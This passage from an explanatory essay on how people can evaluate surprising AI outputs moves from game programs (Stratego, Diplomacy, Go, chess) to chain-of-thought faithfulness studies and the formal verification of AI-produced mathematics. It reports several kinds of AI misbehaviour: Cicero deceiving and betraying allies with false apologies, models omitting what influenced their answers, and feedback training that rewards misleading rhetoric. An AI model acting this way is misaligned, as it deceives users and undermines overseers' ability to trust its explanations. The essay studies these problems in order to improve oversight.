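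The correction can also be abused. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, chose the estimates for the Pluribus hands after seeing the results. With one set, all 14 players appeared to be winning more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because the players win their chips from each other. With other sets, they could "prove" that any given player had won, or that the same player had lost. Sandholm helped create Pluribus, and he and Kim stress that the original analysis was correct. An overseer should require evaluators to fix their estimates before anyone plays a hand.

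### Ataraxos against the best Stratego player

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The pieces have different ranks, and a player learns an enemy piece's rank only when that piece fights. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em.

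On 1 October 2026, Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* reported that Nature had published a paper on Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Sokota and colleagues, who built it, estimate that training cost less than $8,000.

The program learned by playing itself. During a game, its search estimates the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out each candidate move under those estimates and adjusts the probabilities learned in training. Sokota and colleagues also tried letting the search depart freely from those probabilities. The program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it had without search. They explain that the search had begun exploiting quirks in its model of the opponent that other opponents did not share. A move that looked best in isolation was often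 worse than one that fitted the overall strategy.

Players who studied Ataraxos noticed several oddities:

- It often puts valuable pieces near the front, and it puts the flag in a back corner more often than people do, although they consider a corner hard to defend.
- It avoids some common bluffs but uses others that people think are far too risky.
- It takes gambles that people consider arrogant, because they seem to underrate the opponent.
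- It accepts an early draw if pressing on would lose on average, as in game 11 against Niemeijer.

Infobae also quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the program's developers, as saying that Ataraxos can stay calm when its most valuable piece is exposed, while a person may become alarmed. Not rushing to rescue the piece can be sound, because a hurried rescue would reveal its value to the opponent. But this protects the piece only if the program treats exposed weak pieces in much the same way. An observer who saw only the exposed valuable piece could not check this.

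The match tested the whole strategy better than most matches do, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for a weakness he could use repeatedly. He earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, on top of a fee. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered the fixed strategy a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, an archive of all 20 games.

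If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally strong and the games independent, the program would have had about a 0.00026 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer changed his play as he learned, but the margin is too large for this to matter much. Ataraxos could still have a hidden weakness. People used KataGo for years before a trained adversary exposed the ring attack, and 20 games against one person is a much smaller search.

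How well a Stratego program does against people depends partly on whether they know they are playing a program. DeepNash, an earlier program from Google DeepMind, won 42 of 50 online games in 2022 against people who did not know. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including most of its games against the top-ranked players. The online opponents were also weaker, so secrecy explains only part of the difference. This account comes from the developers of a rival program.

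### A naval Germany and an abandoned England

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously. Diplodocus is a program that plays the version in which players cannot talk to each other. Its opening as Germany relies on fleets and leaves the western border open to France, and it is unclear why a strong program would take that risk.

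Dharna and colleagues suggest that the program maximises its average, while experienced people keep a safety margin against bad results. This fits Markus Zijlstra's reluctance to copy the German opening, even though he suspects it would improve his average.

It fits his other example less well. Playing England, Diplodocus abandoned its whole homeland, so it could not build new units. It later fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra says the program often gives up areas people consider vital so it can move into places that are easier to defend. If the homeland was going to fall anyway, leaving may have been the safer choice. He now heads for Scandinavia or Iberia himself when under attack, and reports that this helped him match the program's results for a long time in one tournament.

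In poker, Libratus ignored the risk of large swings in individual hands, but its balanced strategy protected its average result against the worst possible opponent.

Diplodocus's apparent preference for risk may come partly from the scoring rule. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) scored an unfinished game by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. Another common rule gives every survivor an equal share. Suppose a player can have six of the 34 centres for certain or an even chance of 12 or none, and four surviving rivals split the rest about equally. Under the squares rule, the gamble earns about 27% of the points on average and the certain six earn about 16%. Under equal shares, the gamble averages 10% and the certain six earn 20%.

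| Choice | Average score, squared centres | Average score, equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Six centres for certain | 16% | 20% |
| Even chance of 12 or none | 27% | 10% |

Both choices average six centres, but a program that maximises its average score should gamble under the first rule and play safe under the second. A person who values survival is pursuing a different objective and is not necessarily afraid of risk. Similarly, one expert who reviewed Diplodocus's games judged its high-risk plays generally right in single games but too aggressive for a tournament with its own scoring.

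### Whether the strategy depends on the opponents

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six people in each game. The versions had average scores of 27% and 26% over 50 games each, with standard errors of four points. Seven equal players would average 14%. Both versions were clearly better than the average participant but not clearly better than the best, who averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of six points.

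Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which program had played them. One called the more aggressive version of Diplodocus exceptional, another very strong and the third "very weak". The third complained that it abandoned its position for "questionable adventures" that usually failed, including one that took England's forces to Portugal. Each expert saw a different set of seven games, which may explain the disagreement. One spectacular English recovery, chosen for being memorable, is therefore weak evidence that abandoning the homeland is generally sound.

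There is stronger evidence that Diplodocus's success depended on how people play. During training, its developers penalised it for straying too far from a model of human moves, so it learned to do well against human-like opponents. DORA, a program that learned without human games, did very well against copies of itself but averaged only 13% in the same tournament. In games with several players, a strategy that works in one group can fail in another equally skilled group.

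The German naval opening relied on how people usually play France. France had a chance to attack, but Zijlstra says that most French players left Germany alone because they did not see its fleets as a threat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the naval opening scores 35% if France stays away and 5% if it attacks, while an ordinary opening scores 20% either way. The naval opening is better as long as France attacks less than half the time. If French players learn to attack 70% of the time, the naval opening's average falls to 14%. The same opening could therefore be sound this year and a genuine error next year without any change in the program.

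Cicero, which plays the version of Diplomacy with talk, went silent before betraying an ally because a filter blocked honest messages likely to hurt its plans. Afterwards, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it repeatedly on the same player. Like a bluff, the apology worked only because other people who said the same thing were often telling the truth.

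The tournament could not test how opponents would adapt, because every player was anonymous. A better test would be to explain the naval opening to the French players beforehand and have them face it repeatedly, as Niemeijer faced Ataraxos. The tester should record Germany's score and how often France attacks, then compare the results with those of an ordinary opening against the same players. If the naval opening still does better, it does not depend on surprise. If it does worse, it may still be a good choice against strangers, but the program should stop using it once opponents know what to expect.

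## Asking for the system's reasons and inspecting how it chose

Replaying a position or testing a whole strategy can show how good a choice is, but often not why the system made it. An overseer who wants the reason can examine a record of the alternatives the system considered, features that researchers find inside the model, or an explanation written for people. The written explanation is the easiest to read but the least reliable, because a system can produce a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its choice.

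### Records of what the system considered

The same problem arises when a person makes an odd choice in a fast game. In Tetris, players fit falling pieces together against the clock, and few placements are clearly right or wrong. In *When Experts Err*, Sibert and Gray compared people's placements with those of computer models that play well and in a human-like way. When a player and a model disagreed, the researchers used the player's eye movements to look for the cause. The player might be weaker than the model and unaware of a better placement, might be stronger and accepting a worse placement now for a long-term plan, or might have made a true error.

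A player who never looked at the model's preferred spot was probably unaware of it. A player who looked there and then placed the piece elsewhere may have had a plan or made a mistake, and the next few placements should help show which. The study's abstract offers this way to sort disagreements but gives no results to show how well it works.

The search log of a Go or chess program can serve the same purpose. For each candidate move, it can list the number of visits and the estimated chance of winning. Suppose the program played move A, an objector prefers B, and the search used 10,000 visits. The table gives three invented logs for this case.

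| A: visits and estimate | B: visits and estimate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 9,600 visits, 56% | 12 visits, 48% | The program hardly considered B. |
| 7,000 visits, 56% | 2,600 visits, 49% | The program considered B and rejected it. |
| 1,700 visits, 51% | 7,900 visits, 58% | The search preferred B, and a fault led the program to play A. |

If the program hardly considered B, the overseer should make it search B properly. Leela Zero's log, for example, would have shown that it had failed to explore Lee Sedol's move 78. If the program rejected B, the log contains the replies that made B look bad, and a strong player can check them. If the search preferred B but the program chose something else, someone should look for a bug, such as the fail-safe that allegedly chose Deep Blue's rook move.

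A log cannot show that the program's estimates are right. During a ring attack, KataGo's log would show a thorough search and a win probability above 99%.

A language model answering a question keeps no such list of moves. But when it works as an agent, the software around it can record every file it opens and every command it runs. These records show what the agent looked at. They differ from the chain of thought, which the model writes itself.

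### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

A search log shows which lines of play a program preferred but not what those lines have in common. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to identify such common features for AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that many human concepts could be read from the program's neural network, although the program had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have.

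When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which a vector *v* can represent. If a position has activations *z*, the product *v*·*z* measures how strongly the concept is present. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
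2. For each position, they took from the search the line AlphaZero preferred and several lines it rated as worse. They ignored pairs with similar estimates and visit counts, because the choice between them could be arbitrary.
3. They looked for the simplest vector that separated the lines. With *z*⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ for those along a worse one, they minimised the sum of the absolute values in *v*, subject to *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step. For a plan that works by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
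4. They checked whether the concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
5. They checked whether the concept was new. They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games did better. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

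At these rates, about 24 of every 1,000 candidate concepts would survive the teaching test, and 17 or 18 would survive both.

A vector can match a program's choices without influencing them. The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* describes a test for influence in AlphaZero. The researchers pushed the network's activations along vectors for strategic themes that people had already labelled, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on those themes. This suggests that such vectors can affect its play, but the test did not include the newly discovered concepts.

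### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then taught the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former world champions or close to that level. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

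| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). If every puzzle were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be about 4 to 40 percentage points. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

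One puzzle shows what they were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5 and retreated it to e3 only after a black pawn attacked it by advancing to h6. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king weaker, so the detour helps White even though it looks like a wasted move. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

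The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have simply learned to expect strange moves. The later puzzles may have been easier by chance. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

The test also poses a difficulty for an overseer because it rewarded agreement with AlphaZero. People can learn to predict a program's mistakes as well as its good moves, as the Go player who beat KataGo with the ring attack did. Successful teaching shows that a strange choice follows a pattern that people can grasp, but an overseer still has to analyze the positions, as with the pawn on h6, to tell whether the pattern is sound.

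### Whether a model's written reasoning drives its answer

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. Such an explanation can replace other ways of inspecting how the model chose only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It can include reasons that played no part in producing the answer, or leave out something that did.

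Researchers test for omissions by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and an honest explanation should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so readers should not trust an explanation more because it is long.

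Young extended the test to 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate of admission ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's training method predicted it better than the model's size did. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A reviewer who reads only the explanation in the final answer will therefore miss many of these references.

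The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an admission. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about what the user believed, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Another test is to alter the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. The written steps could not have been essential to those answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that correct a mistake internally but leave it in the text. A faulty step in the written reasoning is therefore a reason to check the answer, but it does not prove the answer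 wrong.

How much a model's written reasoning matters depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a model's final answer before it finished reasoning. They compared a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, with a second language model that read only the written reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often identify the final answer almost at once, while the model went on writing as if the question were still open. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the second model both started near chance and improved together.

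Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a substantial mismatch remained even on the hard science questions. Passages of backtracking or sudden realisation appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large change in the favoured answer.

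These results suggest that written reasoning is more informative on hard questions, where an overseer is most likely to need an explanation. But they come from two large models answering multiple-choice questions and may not carry over to a business plan or a diagnosis. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor.

An admission in a model's chain of thought is usually better evidence than an omission. GPT-5.2's mention of a software version suggested that it had seen the release notes, but leaving the version out would not have shown that it hadn't. Evidence from inside the model may eventually fill some of these gaps. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal processing into words at each step and train a classifier on these descriptions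 to detect where the written reasoning departs from that processing.

### Training a model to be convincing

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good, the training rewards both.

Suppose reviewers approve 90% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and half of its answers are wrong. They approve 60% of the answers overall, and 75% of the approved answers are correct. After training, the model is no more accurate, but the reviewers approve 95% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The approval rate has risen to about 78%, but only 61% of the approved answers are now correct, so an overseer can rely less on the reviewers' approval.

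*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from an evaluator, an increase of 48%. In a test called Marketplace, the model also used four kinds of misleading language much more often: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The experiment measured ratings and style, so it does not show how many people would believe a particular wrong answer.

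Part of the problem is that people may rate advice before acting on it. *RLHS* (2025) examined conversations in which a person asks an assistant for advice and rates it at the end. These early ratings often misrepresented how useful the advice was, and training on them made the model serve the person's goals less well. An overseer should likewise be wary of judging an explanation by how satisfying it is to read.

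### Hearing the case against

A reviewer who can't judge a strange output alone could hear from two advisers, one defending it and one attacking it. The hope is that a false argument depends on a false claim, and that a capable opponent will find that claim and reduce the dispute to something the reviewer can check. For example, a club player who can't evaluate a chess position may still be able to follow a four-move sequence that wins a rook.

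Suppose, with invented numbers, that a skilled advocate can make a convincing case for 90% of sound moves and 80% of bad ones. A convincing case then raises the reviewer's confidence that a move is sound from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose a critic can produce a refutation that survives the reviewer's checking for 70% of bad moves but only 20% of sound ones. The reviewer's confidence then rises from 50% to 73% if the critic fails and falls to 22% if the critic succeeds.

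The gain comes from the difference between 70% and 20%, which depends on the reviewer as well as the critic. If the reviewer accepts false refutations as readily as true ones, hearing both sides adds nothing, and it could do harm if the more persuasive adviser is usually the dishonest one.

One direct test is "deception chess", in which a weak player takes advice from stronger players, at least one of whom is secretly trying to make the weak player lose. A tester can compare the choices the weak player makes alone, with the group of advisers, and with a single adviser who may or may not be honest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50% to 70%, the tester would need about 90 independent decisions in each condition. Decisions within one game are not independent, so a handful of games is far too few.

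### Whether Go players came to understand the machines

Professional Go players have had strong programs to study since 2017, so their games offer some evidence on whether people eventually understand moves that once baffled them. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as

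100 − (*Q*(program's choice) − *Q*(player's choice)),

where *Q* is the win probability in per cent. If the program's favourite move has a 55% chance and the player's move has 52%, the player scores 97.

Scientific American reports that the average score stayed fairly flat for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's 2016 and 2017 matches. Players also left known sequences earlier. Their new moves had once been worse than familiar ones on average, but became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to break with tradition and explore. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analyzed 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals and also found that move quality improved after the first public release of such a program.

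In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. Shin and colleagues considered only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work had found no improvement after that point. A full game lasts about 240 moves, and much of the early play consists of standard corner sequences that professionals know by heart. On this reading, players have memorised the sequences that programs play most often and are no better at the stage where most games are decided.

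Shin and colleagues had tested for memorisation and found that decisions also improved after a player had made a move that was new to the database, when nobody could have memorised the whole position. The blogger replies that Go players memorise local patterns rather than whole positions. In one of the blogger's own games, the position was new to a database of 80,000 games from move 7, yet up to move 36 both players made only moves they had memorised as part of local patterns.

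This objection seriously weakens the claim that players understand more, though one player's experience cannot show how much professionals in general rely on memory. Another problem is that the score measures closeness to a program's evaluation, so copying the program raises it even if the player doesn't know why the move is good.

In a newer study that covers more of the game, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another. They had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, added stones at random and recorded which areas changed together. They summarised the strength of these links in a single number called tension. When tension is high, one move can affect several fights at once.

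Professionals since 2016 have sustained more tension than their predecessors, measured over the first 200 moves, so memorised corner sequences alone are a less convincing explanation. But the rise began around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues connect this with early Go programs such as Crazy Stone, though they have no comparison group to separate the programs' influence from other changes in the professional game.

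Tension does not measure skill either, since beginners produce even more of it by starting fights everywhere. In balanced positions, the professionals' error rate rose steadily as fights accumulated, while the programs' rate stayed low. Players seem to have become more willing to enter complicated positions, but they still handle them less well than the programs do.

The essayist Karlsson suggests that players may have improved by absorbing huge amounts of concrete play without relying on explanations. If so, a professional could reliably recognise a sound machine move and still be unable to justify it to an overseer. To check whether a player understands a move or only recognises it, a tester could change a distant part of the board so that the move no longer works. A player who has only memorised the pattern will tend to play the move anyway.

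### Two checks on an explanation

The same idea works for any explanation. If an explanation captures why a system made a choice, it should help people predict what the system will do in positions they have not seen. A tester can prepare 20 new positions with two plausible moves each, give the explanation to only one of two groups of readers, and ask both groups to predict the system's moves. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The stated reason should not apply in half of the positions, because otherwise readers could do well by always predicting the stranger move.

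It should also be clear in advance what result would refute the explanation. "AlphaZero played the bishop to g5 because the queen sacrifice needs a black pawn on h6" meets this standard, because anyone can move the pawn back and search again, and if the sacrifice still works, the explanation is wrong. "The move improves White's long-term chances" fits almost any result, so the overseer learns very little from it.

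A tester can check a language model's stated reason by changing the fact it refers to. If the stated reason for recommending a drug is a blood test result, changing that result should change the recommendation, but reordering the options should not.

An explanation that passes both checks describes how the system chooses, but the choice can still be a bad one. For example, the explanation "KataGo overlooks the danger to a large ring of its own stones" predicts the system's moves well and is easy to test, but the behavior it describes is a genuine error.

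## Checking strange results in mathematics, science and research planning

An explanation matters less when people can check a result without knowing how the system found it. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof even if nobody understands the idea behind it. To check a surprising design for a physics experiment, researchers have to build it, and the only real test of a research plan is to carry it out.

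### What a proof assistant verifies

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The author states the theorem in that language, usually with definitions from a shared library called Mathlib. The proof has to derive the theorem from a few axioms, and a small program at the core of Lean checks each step. Authors can mark a gap with `sorry` or add an unproved assumption as an extra axiom, so a reviewer has to confirm that the proof contains neither. If the proof passes both checks, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however strange the argument looks and whether a person or an AI wrote it.

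In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow do not always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the solution took about 88 hours and the formalisation and verification another 17. The written proof is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe it is technically correct, but that James Maynard of Oxford has found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it. Formal verification therefore let mathematicians accept the result before they understood it, a check nobody had for AlphaGo's move 37.

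### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks only the formal statement that someone wrote, and a small slip can turn it into a different theorem. Mathlib, for example, defines 1/0 as 0 so that division always gives a number. If the writer forgets to exclude zero, the formal statement might be false when the intended theorem is true, or true for an irrelevant reason.

Specialists make such slips too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing the main results of 50 papers in Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement and then asked two AI models to look for errors. In 11 of the 50 statements, these audits revealed mistakes that the human review had missed. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption that the theorem needed. One of these theorems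 limits a positive quantity to at most a multiple of log ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm is zero, so the bound fails. An expert reader would exclude this case without being told, but a Lean statement has to exclude it explicitly.

Another collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to them. Many theorems cannot yet be stated in Lean because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. Browning and colleagues rated 207 papers by how hard their main results would be to state, and they have formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest groups.

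The formal proofs came faster than the formal statements. Less than seven weeks after the 50 statements went online, outside teams had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of them, though they could work from published proofs and did not have to discover new ones. Even so, a reviewer with limited time should usually spend it on the statement and its definitions. Two good tests are to try simple special cases and to look for an unexpectedly short proof or disproof. If a famous open problem seems to have a two-line solution, the formal statement is probably wrong.

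### Whether Lean checked the proof in the paper

A formal proof can be correct while the paper that comes with it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a simple case in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A user gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and asked the model to write the argument in Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The model used the right factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and wrote a correct proof that Lean accepted. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the user's argument was sound.

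Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four additional derivatives of the input. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

They make no claim about whether the paper is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore has strong support, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative lemma has to check it separately.

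### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and that an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean formalisation.

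OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

Experts have checked only a small part of the 722 papers, so three withdrawals don't establish a low error rate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of them had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that Lean has not checked. The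 advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings when International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* covered the release.

A random sample would give a better estimate. If referees checked 20 randomly chosen main results that have no formal proof and found no fatal error, the true rate of fatal errors could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. They would need to check about 60, again finding none, to bring that limit below 5%, and one of these papers can run to 200 pages.

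A mistake in a proof doesn't always make the theorem false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes tests of OSVerify, an AI tool for checking papers, on eleven OpenAI preprints. The tool found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

A manuscript's style is a poor guide to whether it is right. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician whose colleague found one paper unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The Navier–Stokes paper is also very hard to read, yet experts think its result is correct. Rejecting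 most unreadable papers is still sensible, since editors have limited time.

Approval from other AI models can also mislead. In one case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a 2022 conjecture, and OSVerify found a major error that another AI reviewer had missed. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found nothing wrong in three more reviews. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. The three favourable reviews all came from OpenAI systems, so they were hardly independent.

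Experts' expectations should carry less weight once a formal proof exists. On 26 October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Experts had long assumed the hypothesis was true, which is a good reason to examine the disproof closely. If Lean accepts a formal version and experts agree that it states the right hypothesis, their earlier belief should no longer count against it. OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, has a sound mathematical basis. Outsiders cannot check that result because OpenAI has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them.

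### Correct results that are not new or important

A formal proof in Lean can show that a theorem is correct, but not whether it is new, who deserves the credit or whether it is important. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with formal proofs in Lean, described in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. One improved the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Scientific American reports that its proof depends on an argument that was presented as new but had first appeared in a 2016 paper co-written by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University.

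Importance is even harder to check, because mathematicians will learn which ideas matter mainly by trying to use them. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for reusable ideas in 38 of the 372 families, chosen because their problems were prominent. A lemma can remain valid after the main proof fails, so even a failed manuscript may contain something useful. But Xie relied on AI readings, did not run any of the Lean code and calls the judgements of novelty provisional.

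### A quantum experiment that looked like a bug

In science, a calculation can show that a surprising design should work, but someone still has to build it. Dharna and colleagues mention automated searches that proposed quantum optics experiments which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. One such search used Melvin, a program by the physicist Mario Krenn, then in Vienna. Melvin combines standard optical parts, including crystals that emit pairs of photons, and calculates the quantum state that each arrangement would produce. One arrangement appeared to create an entangled state, in which measurements on separate photons are linked. Krenn suspected a bug because he thought those parts could not produce that state.

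Krenn and his colleagues then figured out why the design should work. It aligned the paths of photons from different crystals so that nothing about a photon could reveal which crystal had emitted it. Quantum theory predicts that this can produce entanglement, and physicists had used a similar arrangement for another purpose in the early 1990s. Experimenters later built sources on this principle and measured the entanglement.

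The calculation ruled out a bug, but it assumed ideal parts. Real crystals and mirrors have flaws, and a program that searches thousands of designs may select one that works only because the simulation omits those flaws. An experiment can expose this problem even if no one understands the search.

A claim about GPT-5 failed a much easier check. Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that the model had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Weil had relied on a website that lists such problems as open. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, which was useful but not the breakthrough Weil had announced.

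Krenn doubted his program before he believed its result, whereas OpenAI's researchers announced their result before questioning it. A literature search or a message to Bloom would have prevented the mistake.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

A research plan has no formal proof and often no reliable simulation, so people usually judge it by how promising it looks. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University tested such judgements in two studies of natural language processing, the field that develops language models.

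In the first study, specialists and a language model wrote research ideas on the same topics. Other specialists, who did not know where each idea came from, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

In the second study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned ideas from both groups to different researchers, who each ran the experiments and wrote a short paper. Specialists then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than those for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

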